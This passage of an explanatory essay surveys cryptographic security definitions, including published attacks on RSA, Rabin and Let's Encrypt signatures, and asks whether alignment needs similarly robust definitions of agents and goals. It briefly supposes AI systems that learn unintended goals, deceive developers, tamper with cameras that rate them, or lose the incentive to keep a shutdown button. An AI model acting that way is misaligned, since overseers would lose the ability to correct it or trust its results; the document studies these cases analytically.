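The shared framework doesn't show which definitions are missing. Engineers had combined encryption with authentication codes for decades, but nobody defined the combined goal until 2000. According to Rogaway, people assumed that a system that did both would achieve both goals, although some combinations fail. Soon afterwards, the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme for this task, and Rogaway broke it in less than a day. He credits the definition, because it let him know exactly what a break would look like.

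In 1993, Bellare and Rogaway defined the goal of Needham and Schroeder's protocol, confirming an identity, fifteen years after the protocol was published. Rogaway came to find that goal nearly pointless on its own. Alice learns that Bob was there a moment ago, but the rest of their conversation is unprotected. They need a session key to protect it. Bellare and Rogaway's definition for session keys needed repairs because Rackoff found applications that it failed to protect.

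### Signatures that nobody can forge

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a public key and a secret key, the second signs messages with the secret key, and the third checks signatures with the public key. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest complained that people called such schemes "secure" without specifying against what. They listed several kinds of attack and several kinds of break, then combined the most powerful attack with the least ambitious break.

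1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary asks for signatures on messages of its choice. Each request can depend on the answers to earlier ones.
3. The adversary outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature is valid under the public key and it never asked for a signature on that message.

A signature scheme is existentially unforgeable under adaptive chosen-message attack if every efficient adversary has only a negligible probability of forging a signature on a new message. "Existentially" means that any new message will do, even a meaningless one. The adversary may first request signatures on messages of its choice, picking each one after seeing the earlier signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues justify this access by pointing out that a notary signs more or less any document a client brings.

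Textbook RSA fails this test. The owner signs a number m by raising it to the secret exponent d, and anyone can check the result by raising it to the public exponent e. With the small key used earlier (N = 77, e = 7, d = 43), the signatures on 2 and 3 are 30 and 38. Their product leaves a remainder of 62 when divided by 77, and 62 is a valid signature on 6.

Michael Rabin's signature scheme shows that a proof of security against one kind of attack may not cover another. The signer signs a number by finding one of its square roots modulo N. Rabin proved that forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring N, provided the attacker cannot choose which messages the signer signs. But suppose the attacker can choose, and N is 77. The attacker squares 2 and asks for a signature on the result, 4. The square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The signer doesn't know which one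 the attacker started from, so half the time she returns 9 or 68. If she returns 9, the attacker adds 2 and gets 11, a factor of 77.

The attack follows the same steps as Rabin's proof, with the signer in place of the forger. Many cryptographers concluded that no scheme could both have such a proof and withstand chosen-message attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues built a scheme that did both. A successful forger would help an attacker to factor, but the signer's own answers do not.

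### The attack on Let's Encrypt

The draft Let's Encrypt protocol, ACME, issued certificates, which browsers use to check that a public key belongs to a particular website. To prove control of a domain, an applicant signed a statement with their account key and published the signature in the domain's DNS records, which only its administrator can change. The server checked the signature against the applicant's public key, then checked that the same signature appeared in the DNS.

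*Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04* (Ayer, August 2015) showed how an attacker, Mallory, could pass both checks using a signature that Bob had published for his own domain. Bob's signature is a number, s. Mallory writes her own statement, which the signing software converts to a number m, and makes an RSA key with e = 1 and modulus s − m. To check s, the server raises it to the power 1 and divides by s − m, which leaves a remainder of m. If s is 50 and m is 20, the modulus is 30, and dividing 50 by 30 leaves 20. Mallory makes this RSA key her account key, and the server accepts the signature in Bob's DNS records as one she put there.

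A strict RSA implementation would reject such a key, but the one Let's Encrypt used did not. Ayer's later post, *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015), notes that an attacker can also build a key that every implementation would accept. Let's Encrypt soon blocked the attack and then redesigned the check so applicants publish a hash of their public key instead of a signature. Browsers did not yet trust its certificates, so the flaw never put real websites at risk.

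Mallory did not forge anything by the definition, because she never produced a new signature that was valid under Bob's key. The challenger generates the only key in the game, so the adversary cannot create another key to fit an existing signature.

Researchers have since tried to define what else a signature should guarantee. *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) studies three properties: a signature is valid under only one key, it is valid for only one message, and nobody can re-sign a message they have not seen. The paper's general remedy, BUFF, is to sign a hash of the public key and the message together and attach that hash to the signature.

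They were the first to define the third property, non-resignability, in a cryptographic game. The adversary sees a signature on a hidden message, along with some side information about the message, and must produce a signature on it under a different key. In 2024 Don, Fehr and colleagues showed in *On the (In)Security of the BUFF Transform* that essentially no scheme could meet this definition. The definition allowed any side information that did not reveal the message, including the signature that the adversary had to produce. The attack had no direct practical effect, since attackers rarely get to choose what leaks, but it meant the published proof for BUFF was wrong.

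Don and colleagues proposed a weaker definition and proved that a modified BUFF satisfies it if the hash function behaves like a random oracle. Real hash functions usually process a message block by block. *Sandwich BUFF* (Fehr, Huang and Kastner, 2025) showed that with such a function the original BUFF fails even a weakened definition, because an intermediate result can leak. The paper changed the construction again and proved that the new version works.

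### Universal composability

Signatures were one case among several. Ran Canetti lists encryption, commitment, zero-knowledge proofs and key exchange among the tasks whose first definitions proved too weak once people used the protocols inside larger systems. He looked for a form of definition that would hold in every setting. The first version of his work was titled *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000), and the framework got its present name in *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001).

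Canetti starts by imagining how the parties would carry out a task if they had a perfectly trustworthy helper. One such task is commitment, the digital equivalent of sealing an auction bid in an envelope. In the ideal world, the committer gives a value x to the helper F, who tells the receiver only that a value has arrived. When the committer later asks, F reveals x to the receiver. In the real world there is no helper, and the parties exchange the messages of a protocol π while an adversary A attacks them.

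A third program, the environment E, represents everything outside the protocol, including users and other protocols. It chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs, and can exchange messages with the adversary at any time. In the end it outputs 0 or 1 as its guess about which world it is in. The protocol is secure if for every efficient adversary A there is an efficient simulator S, which attacks the ideal world, such that for every efficient environment E

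| Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S] |

is negligible. Anything an attacker can achieve against the protocol, an attacker could then also achieve against the trusted helper.

Under Canetti's composition theorem, a larger protocol that calls F any number of times behaves essentially the same if a designer replaces every call with a secure protocol for the same task. If the replacement made a noticeable difference, the larger protocol and its surroundings would form an environment that could distinguish the secure protocol from F, which the definition rules out. A designer can therefore analyse a protocol once, in isolation, and use it alongside protocols that do not exist yet.

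Older definitions did not allow this. A non-malleable commitment scheme prevents a bidder who receives a sealed bid from using the same scheme to commit to a related bid, such as one dollar more. Canetti and Fischlin point out in *Universally Composable Commitments* that even when two schemes each have this property, a cheater may be able to turn a commitment in one into a related commitment in the other.

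In the same 2001 paper, they proved that no protocol involving only a committer and a receiver can meet the new definition. Suppose the adversary controls the committer. The simulator has to give F a value when the commitment is made, so it must work out x from the commitment. In older proofs, the simulator could rewind the adversary to an earlier point and see how it responded to a different message. It cannot rewind the environment, which stands for the rest of the world. If the simulator can still extract x from the messages that any receiver would see, then a dishonest receiver can run the simulator and learn x before the committer reveals it.

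The problem disappears if both parties can rely on a random-looking string that neither of them chose, or on a group of helpers, most of whom are honest. In the security proof, the simulator chooses the string and hides a trapdoor in it, which gives the simulator a power no real participant has. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, instead changed the definition, and protocols can meet the new version without any trusted setup.

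Universal composability is the closest cryptography has come to a unified definition of security, but each task still needs its own description of the trusted helper. Koblitz and Menezes list its treatment of signatures among the definitions that later proved deficient. Rogaway thought the framework was perhaps the most important work on definitions at the time, but found it long, complex and less intuitive than direct definitions. He also doubted that describing a trusted helper could capture every requirement. An election, for example, may require that voters be unable to prove how they voted, so that nobody can bribe or threaten them.

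### A theory without an account of the attacker

Cryptographers generalised over everything an adversary might do without a theory of what adversaries want or believe, or how they work. A reduction, such as the one for Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, works equally well on a program someone found by accident and one a spy agency designed.

Zero knowledge and plaintext awareness, the property that Bellare and Rogaway wanted for OAEP, both concern what a party knows, but even they define knowledge by what an efficient program could compute from the information the party has. Neither requires the party to have beliefs in any richer sense.

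One branch of the field did describe the attacker in more detail. *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2000) describes two research communities that had developed largely apart. One used the games and probabilities discussed so far. The other treated an encrypted message as a symbolic expression and gave the attacker a fixed set of rules, such as "from a ciphertext and its key, derive the plaintext". Abadi and Rogaway proved that, for shared-key encryption, two expressions that look the same under these rules correspond to ciphertexts that no efficient program can tell apart. They had to exclude expressions in which a key encrypts itself, directly or through a chain of other keys.

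The symbolic approach suits automated tools, which have found many real flaws, but its attackers can only make moves that somebody has listed. For example, the usual rules for signatures gave the attacker no way to make a second key that would verify an existing signature. In *Seems Legit*, Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019) added this and other missing moves to one tool. The tool then found new attacks on two protocols that earlier symbolic analyses had proved secure, and also rediscovered the attack on Let's Encrypt.

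The duplicate-signature attack is a harder test for the claim that cryptography needs no theory of goals, since the definition failed partly because its designers did not foresee a motive for claiming someone else's signature. But that assumption about motives was in the rule for winning, which the designers based on what they thought worth preventing. They could have closed the gap by letting the adversary win with a key of its own, still without assuming anything about why it might want to. Cryptographers needed a correct account of what users need to protect, even though they could do without one of the attacker's goals.

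### What makes a definition good

Rogaway advises that a definition should first settle what kind of object it is about, and only then measure how good the object is. For example, the function that always outputs 200 zeros still counts as a pseudorandom generator, just a very bad one. He also advises that a definition should have a core idea that stays the same when the details change. In the generator game, D's task is to tell G's output from random bits, whether or not cryptographers limit the number of button presses, and whether they state the result asymptotically or in concrete numbers.

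The definition should be strong, meaning that the adversary's task looks easy, because a scheme that meets a strong definition also meets weaker ones. It must also be achievable, which can conflict with strength. The first definition of non-resignability was so strong that it was useless. The block-cipher definition is also strong, but the Advanced Encryption Standard appears to meet it.

The history of particular definitions suggests two more criteria. Independent attempts to formalise the same idea should agree, as the three definitions of secrecy did once Sloan had adjusted them. A definition should also hold under composition, so that people can combine schemes that meet it without redoing the analysis. Universal composability meets this second criterion best, but it requires trusted setup for tasks as basic as commitment.

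Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people use it and whether they say interesting things with it. This helps identify definitions that are elegant but lead nowhere, though popularity can mislead because, by his own account, researchers worked on confirming identities partly because other researchers did. No new definition can pass this test, since Rogaway thinks definitions are best judged in retrospect. He expects first attempts at complex definitions to contain poor choices or outright errors, and does not think this greatly reduces the value of a good idea.

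## The argument from cryptography to a general theory of agents

Semantic security covers every efficient attack by an eavesdropper, including attacks that nobody has invented. Some AI safety researchers want definitions of similar strength for misalignment, and argue that finding them requires a mathematical theory of agents, goals and optimisation. No one author sets out the whole argument from cryptography, but their essays and talks together supply five premises:

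1. Patching known failures does not protect a system against a strong search for new ones.
2. Cryptography got past this problem by defining security against every strategy an attacker might use.
3. Misalignment is dangerous because AI systems search hard for outcomes that score well.
4. Preventing it therefore requires definitions of goals, optimisation and related concepts that hold up under the same kind of search.
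5. Researchers can find such definitions.

Most of the disagreement is about the last two.

### Strong search in security and in AI

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses very large numbers to explain why normal use reveals so little about deliberate attack. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave and a billion random inputs arrive every second, the first bad one will probably take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to arrive. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, but somebody who understands the program might find a bad input in an afternoon.

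Yudkowsky uses the term "ordinary paranoia" for imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. A programmer worried about the theft of a password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But an attacker who can read one hidden part of the disk can probably read the other, and hiding more keys would hardly help. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file no longer gets the passwords, so the design does not depend on keeping the disk private.

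In the dialogue, the attacker's search matters more than the attacker's hostility. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied this to AI in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. A skilled attacker can put a system into a strange state by chaining together a dozen individually harmless bugs. An AI system that searches a large space of plans can reach equally strange states without attacking anybody, because objectives often take their highest values at extremes. Soares cites an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The winning design did not use the capacitor on the chip. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up an oscillating signal from the test equipment, then played the signal back.

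*Optimization Amplifies*, by Scott Garrabrant, uses a number puzzle to contrast two standards of evidence. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. The puzzle is whether any number greater than 1 has this property in all of bases 2 through 6. A scientist would say that there clearly isn't one, because the chance of satisfying all five conditions shrinks rapidly as numbers get longer. A mathematician would call the question open. The scientist's answer is good enough for somebody who will only meet typical numbers, but it is less reassuring if a powerful search is looking for an exception.

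These examples are good evidence that patches fail against strong search, and the long series of repairs to RSA padding in TLS supports this. They do not show how strong the search must be. One reader of the essay discussed below suggested treating this as an unknown quantity. If the pressure towards misbehaviour is weak, ordinary training may be enough, and if it is moderate, developers may need better oversight. They would need the theory that agent foundations researchers seek only if the pressure is very strong.

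### The radio leak and its True Name

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth begins with a plan he calls obvious and stupid, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and a developer trains an AI system to produce the good ones. The plan can fail in two ways. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the system learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Even if every label is correct, the system may learn a goal that agrees with the labels only in the situations it was trained on. Wentworth compares the second problem to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use condoms.

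Both errors can look minor until the system searches hard. Wentworth attributes this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In his example, planners reward a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it makes, and it produces huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they reward it by weight instead, it makes nails like lumps of steel.

Wentworth gives a counterexample from security to the common conclusion that every measure eventually fails like this. Engineers worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the internal signals and the radio signal. An adversary later recovers information using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had instead made the mutual information zero, no analysis of the radio signal could have revealed anything about the internal signals.

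A radio signal can reveal information about an internal signal even when the two are uncorrelated. For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and it is zero when the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. Here X and XY = X³ both average zero, so the correlation is zero. But an eavesdropper who receives Y learns whether X is 0, which raises the chance of guessing X correctly from one-third to two-thirds.

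Mutual information counts every kind of dependence. It is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values that can occur.

| X | Y | P(x, y) | P(x) P(y) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.195 |

The total is about 0.92 bits. X carries 1.58 bits, so the radio reveals more than half of the signal even though the correlation is zero.

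Mutual information is zero only if receiving Y leaves every probability for X unchanged. This is Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, with a radio signal in place of the ciphertext. Wentworth calls such a formulation a True Name, a mathematical version of a concept that still works as intended under strong optimisation pressure. He wants True Names for the concepts that alignment depends on.

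### Zero information and bounded computation

One commenter on the essay objected that no physical device can achieve zero mutual information. Gravity alone correlates any two objects, and no finite set of measurements can confirm that a leak is exactly zero. Other readers replied that engineers work to tolerances, and that a thick enough lead wall will bring the leak below the chosen tolerance. Engineers also don't need a general method for calculating mutual information, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops without being able to tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

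Wentworth's answer was that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. If a measure is never off by more than ε, the option it ranks highest may be overrated by ε and the best option underrated by ε, so the first is at most 2ε worse than the second. If scores run from 0 to 100 and no score is wrong by more than one point, even an exhaustive search will pick an option within two points of the best. Goodhart's law applies when a measure is accurate for most options and badly wrong for a few. If one worthless option in a million gets the top score, a search of ten random options has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, while an exhaustive search is certain to find it. A True Name can therefore be approximate, but the approximation has to hold even in situations that nobody has tested.

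Another commenter pointed out that two leaks that are harmless separately can together reveal a secret. Let K be one bit of a secret key. The device broadcasts a random bit R by radio, and its power consumption reveals K ⊕ R. Neither signal alone has any mutual information with K, but XORing them gives K. In effect, the device has encrypted K with a one-time pad and then broadcast the pad. The engineers' condition therefore has to cover everything the adversary can observe, taken together. Manger's attack and Lucky Thirteen succeeded against proven schemes because something observable had been left out. One reader defended a weaker claim for True Names, that they rule out unforeseen ways of exploiting a known signal and help engineers organise the search for unknown signals.

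Public-key encryption is a bigger problem for the argument because its security does not depend on revealing zero information. In terms of mutual information, Goldwasser and Micali's scheme reveals the entire message, which stays secret only because an eavesdropper lacks the time to work it out.

A theory of AI modelled on semantic security would need its own hardness assumptions about what an AI system cannot compute. Developers would be making those assumptions about systems they are trying to make more capable. A theory modelled on Shannon's perfect secrecy would need no such assumptions, but it might be as impractical as the one-time pad.

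### From secrecy to goals

Wentworth includes goals and optimisation among the concepts that need True Names because of the two faults in the labelling plan. If labels are a poor measure of what people value, researchers need a better formulation of human values, a way to point to those values so that a machine can work them out, or a formal substitute such as "do what I mean". If the system may have learned the wrong goal, researchers need a mathematical account of optimisers and goals so that they can inspect the system for any that nobody intended.

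These concepts depend on others. In the discussion under the essay, Wentworth imagines a philosopher who introduces an ethical question by supposing that Alice and Bob both want an apple. A researcher trying to program this example asks what "want" means. The philosopher suggests a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Its inputs are variables in Alice's model of the world, so the researcher needs an account of world models, and then of how a variable in Alice's model corresponds to an actual apple. Wentworth expects the right definitions to confirm one another, as the definitions of force, mass and acceleration do in F = ma.

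Cryptography is a poor precedent for this step, because cryptographers defined what they wanted to protect and never modelled their adversary's goals. The corresponding task in AI is to define acceptable outcomes, which is relevant to Wentworth's first fault, unreliable labels. His second fault, a wrongly learned goal, has no counterpart in semantic security, which does not require anyone to inspect the attacker's program and determine its goal. Researchers may still need a theory of goals to identify what an AI has learned to pursue, but the argument for one cannot rely on cryptography's success.

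Yudkowsky's dialogue contains the beginnings of an argument for a general theory of agents. He argues that developers should never run a search that would harm them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing. Following this rule requires recognising such a search inside a system, which a definition of optimisation would help them do. His more concrete advice needs much less theory. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve rapidly overnight, while its operators were away, he replied that the design should not depend on guessing the speed. It should measure improvement and suspend the system after a fixed amount, until a programmer has checked the progress. This removes a questionable assumption, as storing hashes in place of passwords does, and requires no account of the system's goals.

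Soares wants formal definitions partly because they make mistakes easier to find. He imagines a broom, programmed to fill a cauldron, with a button that suspends it. The designers want the button to work, and they want the broom to have no incentive to influence it and to avoid damaging it by accident. One proposal adjusts the broom's scoring so that it expects the same total score whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the incentive to interfere, but the formula is equivalent to treating a press as impossible, so the broom would accept an update that deleted the button's code. In an informal discussion, the proposer could have answered that they hadn't meant that.

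Wentworth also considers whether people might solve the problem without the theory. Competitive markets and reputations produced decent nails before economists had good mathematical models of either, and people used the one-time pad before anyone could prove it secure. He answers that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong, often without knowing which parts of a design mattered. With a powerful AI system, they might not discover a mistake in time to correct it. This is a reason to want a theory, but it does not show that it must be a theory of agents.

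Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, draws on the same period of cryptography for a different method. As he described it in 2021, he proposes a way of training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the system deceives its developers and resists correction. Suppose people rate predicted videos of the future, and the system chooses the plan with the best ratings. It might choose a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras. One such story is enough for him to reject the proposal and look for another. He compares this method to early modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and those stories gradually became definitions such as semantic security.

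On Christiano's account, researchers can build a definition from lists of failures, without starting from a theory of agents. This fits the history of cryptography quite well, since Goldwasser and Micali knew of Lipton's attack on telephone poker before they defined secrecy. Christiano did not expect to end with a literal proof of safety. He put the chance at 25–50% that he would find a strategy for which he could tell no plausible failure story, and he thought the practical work afterwards would far outweigh the theory. He also saw that his stories could never be as exact as a cryptographer's, because a story about the world always leaves something out.

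### The bridge and the unknown failure

Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, two more AI safety researchers, argued over whether a theory can protect against failures its authors have not thought of. Shah asked Kosoy to imagine engineers who have never seen a bridge collapse through resonance, in which small, regular pushes build up into a large swing. He argued that these engineers could not have proved their bridges safe from resonance, because some of the bridges were not safe from it. He thought that theorists dealing with a complex real environment usually either prove nothing or prove something from unrealistic assumptions.

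Kosoy replied that a useful model does not require a list of every failure mode, only "a reasonable set of assumptions". Suppose engineers prove that a bridge stays up under all forces below a certain strength and within a certain range of frequencies. As long as real winds stay within those limits, the proof rules out collapse from resonance, even if the engineers have never heard of resonance.

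Security proofs work this way, but cryptography also has precedents for Shah's worry. The Bluetooth proof, for example, assumed that devices received valid points, but the devices never checked them. Kosoy accepted that the assumptions of applied mathematics are often false. She argued that theorists can calculate how far an assumption can be violated before the conclusion fails, and engineers can then check whether reality stays within that margin. This is easier for wind on a bridge than for an AI system's behaviour in new situations, where nobody yet knows which quantities to measure.

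Shah also argued that a rigorous method may arrive too late. Suppose you must say whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each toss with probability 1%. Another makes no mistakes, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The first machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. If you try to build the second and guess when you fail, you will be right 75% of the time. Shah did not offer this as a model of AI safety as a whole, and the result depends entirely on the numbers. Kosoy answered that researchers can work on realistic models while preparing less rigorous fallbacks, and she saw no reason to give up on the models so early.

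### Differential privacy as a test case

The last premise, that the definitions exist to be found, is hard to judge in advance. Some readers of Wentworth's essay doubted that every useful concept has a True Name, and one asked what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be. A definition can also be exact but fail to capture what matters. MIRI's work on "tiling agents" describes agents that build successors and prove things about them, but the proofs may not be what anybody cares about. Another reader answered that most concepts look messy before somebody understands them, and that early notes on heat or motion would have looked equally unpromising. Wentworth agreed that robustness to optimisation is not the True Name of "True Name", though it may be a sufficient condition.

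Statistical privacy, the problem of publishing facts about a population without exposing the people in it, is a useful test because it was also a messy concept with a long list of failures. The internet company AOL released search records with each user's identity replaced by a random string, and a *New York Times* reporter traced one search history to a woman in Georgia. In Massachusetts, somebody identified the governor's medical records by matching their date of birth, sex and postcode against the voter register.

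*A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, describes how the obvious ways to protect patients' privacy fail. If a hospital answers only questions about large groups, an attacker can ask how many patients have the sickle cell trait and how many patients not named X have it, then subtract to learn whether X has it. Refusing the second question can itself reveal information. If the hospital adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can repeat the question and average the answers.

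Even noise that the attacker cannot average away may be too small to protect privacy. Suppose a database holds one sensitive bit for each of 1,000 people, and every answer about how many people in a group have a 1 is accurate to within 2. An attacker asks about every possible group and rules out each possible database whose counts differ from any answer by more than 2. Any remaining database can be wrong about at most four of the people whose true bit is 0, because its count for that group and the true count are both within 2 of the published answer. The same is true of the people whose true bit is 1. The attacker can therefore pick any remaining database and get at least 992 of the 1,000 bits right. Asking about every group would take far too long, but Dwork reports similar attacks that need only a manageable number of questions.

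According to Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), a rigorous definition of privacy has to specify what counts as a failure, how powerful the adversary is, and what the adversary knows from other sources. For the first, the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed in 1977 that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. This is very close to semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined five years later.

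Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal. Suppose a person's height is sensitive, and an attacker knows only that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then reveals Gross's height, even if it contains no data about her. The general proof uses a one-time pad. The attacker already has a secret encrypted with a pad that anybody can derive from the database's answers, so the attacker can decrypt it only by using the database. This is the same trick as the key split between radio and power consumption. Encryption avoids the problem because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas the attacker on a database may be one of its legitimate users.

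Dwork therefore changed the goal. Instead of asking how much an attacker learns from the database, differential privacy asks how much difference one person's participation makes. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's data. A randomised procedure K for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

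A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the outputs would not depend on anybody's data and would be useless.

An old survey technique meets this definition. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

| True answer | Chance of saying "yes" | Chance of saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
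| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Changing a person's true answer changes the probability of either reply by at most a factor of three, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If an observer thought there was a 10% chance that someone's true answer was "yes", hearing the reply can raise that to at most 25%. The survey can still estimate the fraction p of the group who would truthfully say "yes", because on average 1/4 + p/2 of people will say it. When 350 of 1,000 people do so, the best estimate of p is 20%. The protection weakens with repetition. Each new answer with fresh coins multiplies the bound by three, so after ten answers it is 59,049.

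Differential privacy holds whatever the attacker wants or already knows, and however much computing power the attacker has, so it is closer to Wentworth's ideal than semantic security is. It is good evidence that robust definitions exist outside encryption, and that a long run of failed repairs does not mean a concept is hopeless. But Dwork's definition came 29 years after Dalenius set the goal, and researchers had to abandon the most natural formalisation on the way. The new definition still allows a database to reveal Gross's height, since the database would do so whether or not she took part. Dwork had earlier helped to define non-malleability, and differential privacy follows the same pattern of formalising one danger and leaving the attacker unspecified. It provides little evidence about whether concepts such as goals have definitions this robust.

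The definition also leaves the choice of ε to whoever uses it, and that choice was contentious in the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau added noise to its population figures under a slightly relaxed version of differential privacy. Demographers and state officials complained that the test data were too inaccurate for small areas, and Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the Bureau from using the method. In 2021 the Bureau settled on a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, well above the values in its earlier tests. This makes e^ε about 330 million. That is a worst-case bound for the entire release, so the actual risk to any one person may be far smaller, but the formal guarantee is very weak. Both sides could calculate the guarantee for a given ε, but they still had to argue about how much accuracy to give up for it.

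## Proposed formal definitions of agents, goals and optimisation

Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of agents, goals and optimisation, and these attempts provide some evidence on whether robust definitions exist. The standard definition comes from economics, and most of the others try to fix its flaws.

### Expected utility and AIXI

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number, the utility, to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a drone assigns a utility of 1 to delivering a pizza and 0 to failing to deliver it. If it estimates that one route succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%, it takes the first.

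John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from four conditions on preferences. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states them for lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never run in a circle. Small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers. Any agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. Levine explains that one reason to expect this of capable systems is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that brings it back to where it started, but poorer.

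Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea to an agent that has to learn about its environment. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, with more weight on those that shorter programs can simulate. It discards the environments its observations contradict and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but it is uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

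### The triviality problem

Neither theory helps an observer decide whether a particular system is an agent, because some utility function makes any behaviour optimal. Let π be the system's policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. For each complete history h, define

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy π is optimal under a utility function that assigns the maximum value, 1, whenever the system acts as π does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday versions of the problem. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits every system equally well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not rule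 out such utility functions, because it leaves open what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include the system's own actions, a utility function can reward those actions directly.

Goals are hard to infer even without contrived utility functions. A driver who turns north may want to reach the airport and believe it is to the north, or may want to avoid the airport and believe it is to the south. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone is not enough to determine which combination of goal and beliefs is correct. The difference matters because, given an accurate map, the two drivers would go in opposite directions.

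### Agents inside their environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that AIXI is separate from the world it acts on. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold every possible game in his head and never needs to think about his own brain. Emmy has no such clearly defined inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and she might modify her own parts.

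Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory of agents embedded in their environment into four problems: how such an agent should choose actions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can build a more intelligent successor that respects its goals, and how it can avoid creating subsystems that work against it.

They illustrate the first problem with a program that should collect as much money as possible and can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. The program searches for proofs about how much each choice would bring. If it proves that the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the program finds a proof of S, it takes the $5. Both halves of S are then true, the second because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.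 The program can therefore prove that S is true if S is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any sentence with this property is provable. A program that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

A security game specifies exactly what the adversary sends and receives. Emmy, the embedded agent in "Embedded Agency", has no such boundary with her environment. Manger's attack and Lucky Thirteen worked because real servers had outputs that the security games left out. A theory of embedded agents would have to work without a fixed list of inputs and outputs from the start.

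### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to them. The definition excludes many trivial cases, such as a rock that happens to fit a pipe. The rock blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

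Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. The first row of the table describes this situation, and the other two rows each change one feature.

| Mouse moves as intended | Cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
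|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

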